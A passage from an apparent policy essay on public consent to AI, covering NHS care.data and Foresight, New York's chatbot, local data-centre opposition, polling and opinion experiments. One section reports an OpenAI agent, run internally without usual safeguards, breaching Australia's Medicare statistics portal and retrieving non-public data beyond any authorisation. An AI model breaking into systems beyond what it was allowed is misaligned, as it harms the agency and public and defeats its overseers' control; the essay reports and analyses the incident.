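The NHS in England had clear legal authority for care.data, a plan to copy patients' records every month from family doctors (GPs) into a central database. A 2012 law let a new national body collect the records, and GPs' contracts required them to hand the records over unless a patient opted out. Although care.data was not an AI project, hospitals and agencies that want to train or run AI on patient records face much the same problem.

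The NHS sent leaflets about its data-sharing scheme, care.data, to 26.5 million households. According to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*, the leaflets did not mention care.data directly and were not addressed to individual patients. They contained no opt-out form, and they explained the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, although the national data body had acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases. Within weeks, patients and doctors were objecting so strongly that the NHS suspended the scheme in February 2014.

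Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, attribute the failure to the lack of a social license. They draw partly on the mining literature and partly on the sociologist Everett Hughes, who wrote in the 1950s that society gives certain professions a license to do things other people may not. *The social licence for data-intensive health research* credits Carter and colleagues with bringing the concept into research on health data.

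On this account, the planners misjudged what the public would accept. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences had argued that patients would tolerate freer use of their records than cautious regulators allowed, and urged the system to be bold. But most evidence of patients' support came from people who had agreed to join a particular study, often about a disease they had. Such people know what the study is for and may feel good about helping. It doesn't follow that they would support the monthly copying of everyone's records for purposes not yet specified.

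Carter and colleagues identify three faults in care.data. The first is that it lacked what they call warrants of trust, the signs people use to judge that a scheme is safe without studying it. Patients who join medical studies often pay little attention to the details of a consent form, but a proper form and a doctor they know reassure them. An unaddressed leaflet that looks like junk mail makes people more wary. On this view, more information would not necessarily have saved care.data, because people needed a reason to believe that someone was protecting them.

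The care.data scheme also changed the GP's role, because details patients had shared in confidence would leave the surgery every month by default. Doctors worried about losing control of the data, and the NHS gave them no extra time or money to discuss opting out with patients, even patients in care homes.

People could not be sure care.data served the public good. One of its six official aims was to drive economic growth by making England the world's default location for health research. Patients who would gladly help cure a disease may object to helping an insurer set prices, and the NHS left it unclear who would get the data and on what terms.

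This explanation is persuasive, but Carter and colleagues based it on earlier research into why people take part in studies, and did not interview people who objected to care.data. It therefore can't show which of the three faults mattered most, or whether the NHS could have saved the scheme by fixing one. GPs' opposition alone might have been enough to stop it, since they held the records.

In Thomson and Boutilier's pyramid, care.data failed at the legitimacy level, even though Parliament had approved the law behind it. Carter and colleagues propose three conditions for such schemes: two-way communication, no exploitation of those who contribute, and service of the public good. The public good can include making money if someone holds the users of the data to account. They do not conclude that everyone must agree before a scheme goes ahead. They contrast England with Scotland, where researchers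 held public discussions and then chose between consent, anonymisation and official authorisation for each proposed use, without needing a new law.

The NHS closed care.data for good in July 2016. In 2021 it tried again with a new collection of GP records. More than a million people opted out in a single month, and ministers postponed that scheme too.

### Generative AI in health, city government and universities

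In 2025 the same dispute arose again over Foresight, a generative model that researchers in London were training on the de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. Foresight is based on Meta's Llama 2 and predicts the next event in a patient's medical history much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The researchers worked inside a secure NHS system, and the NHS had approved the project as COVID-19 research.

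The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told them that GP data collected for COVID-19 research would be used to train an AI model. NHS England paused the project in mid-2025, within weeks of its public announcement. As with care.data, the records came from GPs, who are legally responsible for them and so have the kind of leverage that Wikipedia's editors had.

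The pause is weak evidence of what patients thought. Few of the 57 million people are likely to have heard of Foresight by then, and many might have approved of it. The two professional bodies objected to how the NHS had used its permission, which is a question of legitimacy, and their objection did not depend on public protest. The NHS also gave up little by pausing, since no clinic relied on the model yet.

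New York City kept its business chatbot online for nearly two years after its serious mistakes became public. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer questions from business owners. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found it telling employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city. Mayor Eric Adams left it running with stronger warnings. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down, calling it unusable and a waste of about half a million dollars while the city faced a large budget gap.

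The chatbot survived almost two years of bad publicity. It was stopped only by a new mayor, who needed savings and had no reason to defend it. The election mattered, though hardly anyone can have chosen a candidate because of the chatbot. The chatbot might still have survived if it had been cheap or had worked well.

California State University kept its deal for ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities, and rolled out the tool despite objections from some professors. It announced in February 2025 that it would provide the tool to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff, at a cost of about $17 million. The professors objected that the university was buying a tool many of them associated with cheating while its campuses were cutting courses and jobs.

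Those professors had less leverage than the GPs. The university's central office could buy the licenses without their help, and teachers who disliked ChatGPT could leave it out of their own courses, which also made the plan easier to tolerate. Students whose lecturers use AI to mark essays are in a weaker position, because changing university halfway through a degree is expensive.

Governments also buy generative AI unknowingly, when their contractors use it. In 2025 an Australian government department published a report by Deloitte, costing about A$440,000, on the computer system used to penalise welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited research that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay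 the last instalment of its fee. The department kept the report's recommendations. One reader's scrutiny and the department's contract with Deloitte were enough to get a partial remedy within about three months, without a broad public campaign.

As with companies, a few well-publicised cases can't show how often public bodies give in to objections. In these cases, though, the size of the protest was a poor guide to the outcome. The NHS stopped after two organisations with control over its data complained, while New York kept its chatbot running after a widely reported investigation found it giving illegal advice.

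### An OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency. Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, had not bought or approved the agent.

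Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
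| 11 September | Services Australia staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been informed | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, and at least another 29 to tell the agency. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours until a daily check. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in.

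The Australian government's public criticism focused on how long OpenAI took to disclose the Medicare hack. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks (The Queenslander, 29 September 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*).

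On 10 November the government announced plans to respond to such incidents with a new AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could penalise companies for breaking mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models, or failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, including one for a new offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply to companies that develop a harmful AI model and do not take reasonable steps to stop the harm.

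None of these rules was law when ministers announced them. The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and it was already working on national AI standards, so the breach may have strengthened or sped up rules that were coming anyway. Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor and said a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. He did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

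A duty to report incidents rapidly would address the 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. It would do less about the 54 days before that, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, and it would not address an unread inbox. The government has not published the full review, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, so outsiders can't judge how well the review examined the government's own nine days. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people capable of testing the models would come from.

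Auditors had already warned Services Australia about its handling of cyber incidents. In June 2024 they found its arrangements only "partly effective" and not good enough to keep services running after a major attack, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The Australian National Audit Office records that the agency agreed to 10 recommendations. An audit can find a weakness long before the public knows of it, but it rarely puts much pressure on a minister. The breach did put pressure on ministers, and Albanese announced a regulator within seven weeks of his speech.

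The pressure also had a different target than in most social license disputes. Australians had no AI tool at Services Australia to reject, and complaining to Medicare could not have stopped OpenAI's internal tests. Their government responded by threatening to change what the law allows OpenAI to do. In Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton's terms, a loss of social license would have put pressure on the company through its legal license, if Australians had in fact become more distrustful.

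### Polling before and after the breach

The best available comparison gives little sign that Australians' views of AI changed after the breach. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asks people whether AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its risks or the reverse. The share choosing the risks rose from 52 percent in 2024 to 64 percent in March 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). After the breach became public, Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reported a new figure of 65 percent.

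A one-point rise could easily be chance. The March poll interviewed 2,013 people, according to the website Property Update. If the later poll was about as large, the difference would have to be around 3 points for sampling error to be an unlikely explanation. The 12-point rise, by contrast, was complete three months before the agent accessed the portal.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Xinhua does not give the dates of the later interviews, so some people may have answered before the news broke. And the question is about AI and society, so someone could come to distrust OpenAI, or Medicare's computer security, much more without changing their answer.

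Measures of trust in OpenAI look more relevant, but they mostly predate the Medicare breach. In *Bunnings on top but Australians don't trust major supermarkets or tech companies*, Dobbin (2026) reports that OpenAI fell four places to become the 12th most distrusted brand in the polling firm Roy Morgan's ranking of Australian opinion, and attributes the fall to concerns about data use and privacy. The breach is unlikely to explain the fall, because the ranking covers the 12 months to September 2026 and the breach became public only late that month. Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand; but distrust continues to grow*, published on 24 August, had already reported growing distrust of OpenAI.

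Trust in the government had also been falling for years, so a single incident in 2026 can't explain the decline. In the Scanlon Foundation's annual survey, the share of people who trust the federal government to do the right thing always or most of the time fell from 54 percent in 2020 to 31 percent in 2026 (Xinhua, *Growing number of Australians are pessimistic about the future, survey finds*, 2026). The 2020 figure was unusually high. Andrews wrote in 2022 that the pandemic's "bubble of improved trust" had arguably already burst.

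Other polls show opinion at only one point in time. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 51 percent of 1,442 Australians said they would not use a personal AI agent and 26 percent said they would consider it. Half would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking with them first, and only 25 percent approved even of letting it add items to a shopping list. The breach may have contributed to this caution, but nobody asked the same questions in May. Australians also worried about government use of AI before the breach. *NSW privacy survey highlights concern over AI and data breaches*, from Digital Watch, reports that 70 percent of respondents in a New South Wales survey were concerned about the state government using AI and automated decisions.

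Comparing results from different pollsters could make public opinion appear to have shifted sharply when it had barely changed. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), published in February, found that 46 percent of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Lowy's figure after the breach was 65 percent, 19 points higher, but Lowy had already found 64 percent in March. Nearly all of the gap must therefore come from how the two organisations chose people and worded their questions.

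The government reacted strongly to the breach without clear evidence that public opinion had moved. It did not need that evidence because two thirds of Australians already thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, which made new rules politically safe. A foreign company's hack of Medicare was also easy for a prime minister to condemn.

### What officials weigh when they adopt AI

Officials mostly cite practical obstacles to using AI in their organisations. In a 2023 survey of 87 government bodies by Britain's National Audit Office, 70 percent said a shortage of people with AI skills was a barrier, and 62 percent cited access to good data. In the United States, officials interviewed by the Government Accountability Office (2025) about generative AI described difficulty complying with existing federal rules, including those on privacy, and finding the technical resources and money.

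Projects also fail for reasons unrelated to protest. In January 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had dropped at least six AI prototypes for the welfare system. Officials said such tools were hard to make reliable, test thoroughly and expand beyond a trial. Public distrust did not cause most of these cancellations, and possibly caused none of them.

These accounts probably understate the influence of expected objections. An official who tells an auditor that a project has legal problems may be partly worried about press coverage of a lawsuit. Surveys of barriers also don't count tools that managers abandoned early because they feared a protest. Officials have a reason to cite a lack of money or staff, since an auditor's report may help them get more.

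An experiment could separate officials' reasons for rejecting AI tools better than a list of barriers can. Researchers could show officials pairs of imaginary tools and ask which they would adopt, randomly varying the cost, data quality, legal advice and level of public opposition. Suppose officials chose a tool 60 percent of the time when the public was indifferent, but 45 percent when most people opposed it and 30 percent when the data was poor. Opposition would then have half the effect of poor data. Varying who objects would be just as informative, because the Foresight case suggests that a letter from a doctors' association may influence officials more than an unfavourable poll.

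Public bodies' use of generative AI has grown quickly. The Government Accountability Office counted 32 uses at 11 American federal agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Many are internal tools for writing and searching, which the public rarely sees. Employees also adopt the tools without waiting for their employer to decide. When the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 938 British public service workers around the end of 2023, 22 percent already used generative AI at work, and only about a third said their employer had given them clear guidance. Patients and claimants had no announcement to object to, and in some offices managers had made no decision that an objection could reverse.

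## Local consent to data centres

Nadella was speaking loosely when he warned that the AI industry could lose its permission to use energy, but a town council can refuse that permission in a formal vote. AI models run in data centres, which are warehouse-like buildings full of computers. According to *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive* (Isenstadt, 2026), the United States had more than 4,000 data centres in operation by August 2026 and over 3,000 more proposed or in progress.

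Data centres are the part of generative AI most like a mine, because each has a site and therefore neighbours. Those neighbours bear burdens they can see or hear. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists the usual worries: demand for water and electricity, the amount of land used, and noise from cooling systems and generators. The developer needs permits from officials the neighbours elect. In return, the town may get property tax and construction work, but few permanent jobs.

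A data centre developer refused in one place can try the next county, whereas the mining company at Esquel could not move the ore. A refusal is therefore much more likely to protect the town than to reduce the total number of data centres.

### How an objection stops a project

A developer usually starts by asking a council to rezone farmland for industrial use. The council holds a public hearing, where opponents present petitions. The council can then refuse the request, or change its zoning rules so that the project no longer fits. In Wake County, North Carolina, a developer gave up on a 250-megawatt data centre and blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. Fortune (2026) reports that the withdrawal also followed protests, petitions and public meetings about water, air quality and costs.

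The project also needs the local utility to agree to supply power, and in many states a public commission reviews the contract or the rates. Opponents can use that review to contest who pays for new lines and power plants. One Wake County resident, Lorraine McAvoy, said the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility". In March 2026 South Dakota's governor signed laws that make large data centres cover infrastructure costs, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition.

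A moratorium freezes new permits while officials write rules. New York has begun a statewide moratorium on the largest data centres, and Cleveland's council has paused new standalone data centres. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments adopting such restrictions before any developer has proposed a project. A pause can badly damage a project that would take only 12 to 18 months to build, because the customer may rent computers elsewhere in the meantime.

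Residents who lose at the council can sometimes collect signatures and put the decision on the ballot. Either side can also go to court. In Emporia, Kansas, a city commissioner sued two residents who were petitioning for a ban on data centres, seeking to block a separate petition to remove officials from office.

### Wilmington and Saline Township

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, passed four rezonings that opened about 546 acres of countryside to data centres. Opponents collected enough signatures to put all four on the ballot on 3 November. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but the vote went ahead, and voters overturned every rezoning by about 80 percent, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026).

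The deal had collapsed before the vote, though the prospect of a vote may have contributed. The vote removed the zoning, so the next developer will have to ask for it again. The council had followed the law, but most voters still did not accept its decision, so the project never got past the lowest level of Thomson and Boutilier's pyramid.

Saline Township in Michigan won concessions from a data centre developer after first rejecting its project. In September 2025 the township board refused to rezone farmland for a data centre meant for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use. The board settled within weeks. Related Digital agreed to limit noise, use a cooling system that reuses its water, and pay about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and a community fund. In December the state's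 utility regulator approved the power contracts, despite complaints that the regulator had not held a full hearing.

The refusal got the township better terms. But the board settled under threat of a lawsuit that a small township could hardly afford to lose, and residents did not vote on the settlement, so it barely counts as consent. The developer obtained a legal license and paid for some of the harm, which may be enough for neighbours to tolerate the project.

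### Counting the projects that stopped

The most recent count comes from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. It found that community opposition stopped 16 American data centre projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16, and zoning bans ended four. Developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

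Denials and bans are easy to verify, but it takes more judgment to tell whether local opposition caused a withdrawal, because the developer may have lost its financing or its main customer without saying so.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* gives much larger numbers because it counts projects that opponents delayed as well as those they stopped. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports the second-quarter figures. A third series, from the news site Heatmap, counts only cancellations over local opposition. It recorded two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026).

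| Source of count | What it includes | Period | Projects | Planned investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap | Cancelled | All of 2025 | 25 | Not given |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | Jan–Mar 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | Apr–Jun 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | Stopped | Jul–Sep 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae leaves out delays, so the drop across the last three rows does not mean that opposition is collapsing. Within each series the counts mostly rise, although Data Center Watch's fell between the first two quarters of 2026. Some of the longer-term rise must come from there being more projects to oppose.

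Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security firm. It publishes summaries for free and sells the project-level data to people worried about political risk, so it has a reason to overstate that risk. Relae's interest is less obvious, but it too may gain clients if developers worry more about local opposition.

None of these counts is expressed as a share of all projects. Sixteen projects is about half a percent of the 3,000 or more that were proposed or in progress in August, and the 75 blocked or delayed in the first quarter would be about 2.5 percent. The rate is surely far higher among projects that face a contested vote, and many of the proposals would never have been built anyway. Still, local opposition did not stop most projects in any of these quarters.

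Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports 833 groups opposing data centres in 49 US states, about twice as many as at the end of 2025. In the first six weeks of 2026, state legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centres, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

### The November ballots

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker built by Lundry. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them. Trapnell counts 41 measures, with that side winning all but one. The totals probably differ because the two lists include different kinds of measures. Lundry's includes any measure whose question is about data centres, even non-binding advisory votes.

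All 13 measures in which a "yes" meant allowing a data centre failed, while 33 of the 34 in which a "yes" meant restricting them passed. The results therefore can't be explained by the tendency of unsure voters to vote no. Restrictions won average support of 81 percent in advisory votes on whether to have data centres at all, 79 percent on specific projects, 78 percent for complete bans and 74 percent for moratoria.

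These towns were unusual, because a measure reaches the ballot where opponents have collected signatures or officials are already worried. Only about 260,000 people voted on all 47 measures combined. The results are good evidence that organised opponents win when they can force a vote, but much weaker evidence about counties where nobody has started a petition.

### What companies offer

Developers have begun to offer communities more. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates that cover the full cost of supplying its data centres, to replace more water than it uses, and to stop asking for local property tax cuts. In August the *Wall Street Journal* reported that technology companies were offering job guarantees, investment in clean water and other local benefits, according to a summary on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. In one Louisiana parish with a Meta data centre, the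 benefits included $50,000 bonuses for teachers.

The best evidence that conditions affect public support is a poll by Tony Fabrizio, President Trump's longtime pollster. Registered voters opposed building more data centres without conditions by 65 to 24 percent, but 61 percent would allow construction with conditions and 28 percent would prohibit it (Isenstadt (2026), in *Trump pollster gives GOP a data center survival guide*). Fabrizio advised Republican candidates to demand that developers supply or pay for their own power, protect other customers from higher bills and safeguard local water. He also told them not to make jobs their first argument, and to insist on enforceable conditions rather than voluntary promises.

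The evidence on offers to communities comes from a poll, and there is no comparable evidence that an offer has changed a vote. In Ashville, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters rejected a deal the village had signed with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centres and a gas plant.

Only 28 percent of voters want to prohibit data centres, yet complete bans won 78 percent of the vote in the four places that voted on them. Those places were probably more hostile to begin with, but the ballots also offered no middle option. A resident who would accept a data centre that paid its own way, but doubts the council would make it pay, has good reason to vote for a ban. If many voters reasoned this way, a more generous offer would achieve little until someone they trusted could enforce it.

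### The Senate campaign memo

In August 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, warned leading AI companies in a private memo that hostility to data centres was endangering Jon Husted, the Republican senator for Ohio. Axios obtained the memo, and Isenstadt reported its contents on 19 August. Husted's Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, had spent millions of dollars on advertisements calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". Brown led by 8 points in a Fox News poll.

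The memo's larger claim was that if Husted lost and data centres got the blame, other politicians "will not go near the next one". The committee wanted the companies to explain who benefits, who pays and why a community should want a data centre. It had an obvious interest in alarming them, since it was asking wealthy companies to help with its problem.

Husted lost to Brown, who led by 48.5 to 46.6 percent with 88 percent of the vote counted, in a state Trump had won by 11 points in 2024, according to Stevenson (2026) in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*. In a race that close, data centres could have made the difference, but so could many other factors. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, had told Stevenson before the vote that the biggest factor was the collapse in Trump's popularity. Even Garofalo (2026), who works for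 a group that campaigns against corporate power, lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party alongside the revolt in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*.

Other evidence from the election has similar problems. The Kansas Press Association's *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but people readily agree that an issue matters when asked about it by name. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports an analysis by a group called Humans First. In a Democratic landslide, though, most Republican counties probably swung away from the party, so the useful comparison is with similar counties that had no project. The *Daily Yonder*, which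 covers rural America, found a mixed effect in rural counties, according to the planning news site Planetizen.

Politicians can act before better data is available. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, who had earlier welcomed data centres, ordered "strict guardrails" for them the day before the memo became public. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The memo's forecast can come true simply because enough candidates believe it.

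### Are people voting against AI?

Isenstadt reports that AI executives and senior Republicans think data centres have become a stand-in for AI and the companies that make it, and that residents blame the centres for the jobs AI may destroy. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, describes the November votes as a fight against "tech oligarchs". The bans that councils pass before any developer has appeared fit this view fairly well, since residents have no data centre noise to complain about yet.

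Others think people object to data centres much as they would to any large industrial plant. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) finds anger over utility costs and pollution, and connects it to campaigns that Black environmental organisers had run for years. Lundry calls the midterms an election about affordability, in which data centres were the part of the issue voters could see.

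Fabrizio's poll supports the second explanation. Most respondents would allow construction given a promise to protect water and electricity bills, which would be unlikely if they mainly wanted to punish AI companies. The 28 percent who would still prohibit data centres are roughly an upper limit on the share who object to AI itself, since some of them may object only to the noise or the loss of farmland.

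Voters defeated only one restriction. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring extra review of large industrial projects in general. This is weak evidence that people are harder on data centres than on industry in general. But across the country, the wording made only a modest difference. Restrictions averaged 76 percent support where the ballot named data centres and 64 percent in the nine measures where it did not, or about 69 percent without Harwood.

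Local burdens probably account for most of the opposition, with dislike of AI making people less willing to accept them. A survey experiment could test this by describing the same building, with the same power and water use, and randomly telling respondents that it will run AI, store hospital records or operate as a factory. If opposition barely differed between the groups, developers could win consent by paying for the burdens they impose, but such payments would not be enough if opposition were much higher for AI.

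### What a refusal means for AI users elsewhere

A hospital that drafts letters with a language model does not need a data centre in its own town. Its supplier can use any of thousands of existing data centres, and if one county refuses a new one, the developer can look for land in another. Local refusals affect the hospital only if there are enough of them to make computing scarce and expensive. Suppose the hospital pays $100,000 a year for the tool, of which $30,000 covers computing. If shortages raised the price of computing by 20 percent and the supplier passed on the whole increase, the hospital would pay $6,000 more a year, which would rarely be enough to end the project.

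Shortages also have causes besides local opposition. The data firm Sightline Climate warned in a report that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists limited power and scarce grid equipment as causes of delay, alongside local opposition. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own forecasts of data centre construction, disputes claims of delay on that scale but agrees that some projects are behind schedule and others have been cancelled.

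Companies that train the largest models are more exposed to local opposition because they need huge amounts of power in one place and have fewer sites to choose from. Wider bans would also be harder to avoid than local ones. A developer can leave Wilmington for the next county, or New York for another state, but Planetizen reports that some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives now want a national moratorium on new data centres. Even a national moratorium would leave existing data centres running, so Wilmington residents who voted against the rezonings may still get letters their hospital drafted with AI, a use they had no vote on.

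## What experts and politicians can change

Few people study a technology before forming a view of it. Many rely on opinion leaders, people whose views influence those of others. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld noticed their influence while studying American voters in the 1940 presidential election. In *Personal Influence* (1955), he and Elihu Katz described a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the mass media to opinion leaders, who interpret them for everyone else. Most of these leaders were ordinary people, such as a neighbour who followed the news closely. Later researchers added more steps because opinion leaders have opinion leaders of their own. Many people also get ideas directly from the news.

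Suppose a senator says that a hospital's letter-writing tool invents diagnoses. Some listeners may turn against the tool because they follow the senator's lead, and others because they have learned that it makes dangerous errors. The second group would have reacted the same way if a nurse had told them. The hospital may win them back by fixing the tool and proving that it works, but it can do little about the senator's followers until the senator changes position.

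People follow leaders on some subjects. Ma and Miles (2025) described a hypothetical American free trade agreement to survey respondents and randomly varied which parties backed it. Support dropped when people heard that their own party opposed the deal or that the other party supported it. Hearing this also made them more likely to look for more information. AI may differ from trade, because neither American party had a settled position on it when researchers ran the first experiments.

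### Expert comments and an algorithmic boss

Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University tested whether experience of AI or information about it does more to change views on its use in government. *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (King's College London, 2026) summarises their experiment, which began in February 2023 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. The researchers asked American workers whether a predictive algorithm should replace human officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols, who gets food stamps and whom to release on parole. Workers generally opposed the idea, especially when the decision was about punishment.

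Margalit and Raviv then offered further work, either cataloguing short texts for $1 or rating comments for $3. Three days later, each worker heard that an algorithm, or a named member of staff, had judged them suitable or unsuitable for the better-paid job. The researchers had actually assigned these verdicts at random, and the two jobs were the same task under different names. Some workers took the verdict personally, including one who wrote, "Danielle has no idea who I am or what I can do."

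Participants read eight comments by experts and rated how positive or negative each one was. They were randomly assigned comments that were mostly favourable to AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion trends. A favourable comment might be that AI makes more consistent judgments than tired or emotional humans, and a critical one that it can discriminate by race even without data on race. In each set about AI, seven comments leaned one way and one leaned the other.

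Workers gave their views on AI in government again right after the task, and a third time four to seven days later (weeks, according to the university's summary), in a survey that seemed to come from a different employer. Of the 2,375 people Margalit and Raviv invited, 1,502 completed this third survey.

Working for an algorithm had no detectable effect on those views, whether it had given the worker the good job or the bad one. The largest estimate was 0.010 on the researchers' scale of support, with a margin of error of about 0.015. Even at the top of that margin, the effect would be little more than half that of favourable comments, which raised support by 0.043 to 0.045.

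On individual questions, favourable comments made people 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and critical comments made them 8 points less likely. The comments also changed opinions on using AI in decisions about food stamps and homeless shelters. They had little effect on opinions about using it for parole or restraining orders, where support was lowest to begin with.

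Sceptical workers became more supportive after reading favourable comments, and supportive workers became less so after reading critical ones. Of those who read favourable comments, 26 percent found the one about AI's accuracy most persuasive, compared with 6 or 7 percent for each of the comments about human moods and tiredness. An agency defending a tool would probably do better to publish the tool's error rate than to criticise its own staff.

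The finding about the boss supports an explanation suggested by the surveys, that people judge AI's effect on society separately from its effect on them. It also counts against the hope that people will accept AI in government once they get used to it elsewhere. But the experiment involved only a single decision worth $2, and someone refused a visa by an algorithm might generalise more readily from that experience. The people the algorithm had assigned were, however, less satisfied and put in less effort, much like employees who neglect a tool they don't want.

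The experiment is also dated. Only 15 percent of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, and the questions were about predictive algorithms, not language models. Because every comment came from an expert, some workers may have deferred to the experts rather than learned from their comments.

### The same facts from a scientist and a journalist

Researchers can separate the effect of a message from the effect of its source by keeping the text the same and changing who is credited. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta did this with 2,142 American adults in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025). Some read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. For each message, half the texts credited a scientist or scientific study and half credited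 a news article, which made four groups. A fifth group read nothing.

Respondents then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). People who had read nothing averaged 8.5. The table shows the change from that average.

| Message | Scientific source | News source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Critical | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist reporting a scientist's work made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes, preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and with that many comparisons one such result could easily be chance. People therefore seem to have learned from the text itself. But the two sources are very similar, so we can infer little from this result about how people would react to a senator or an AI company.

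Beliefs changed much more than policy preferences. The critical text lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 29 points overall but raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5 points. The favourable text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points.

Both texts also affected opinions on other kinds of AI. The favourable one described energy use in buildings but made people more willing to pay for a chatbot. People who read the critical one said they would use chatbots less and became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. If people treat AI as a single thing, a hospital's letter-writing tool can lose support because of a news story about power stations. However, respondents answered within minutes of reading, so some may have been repeating what they had just read.

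What a text says about AI seems to influence readers more than its style does. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which describing AI in human terms had a negligible effect on readers, while texts about AI's risks changed their views within a single session.

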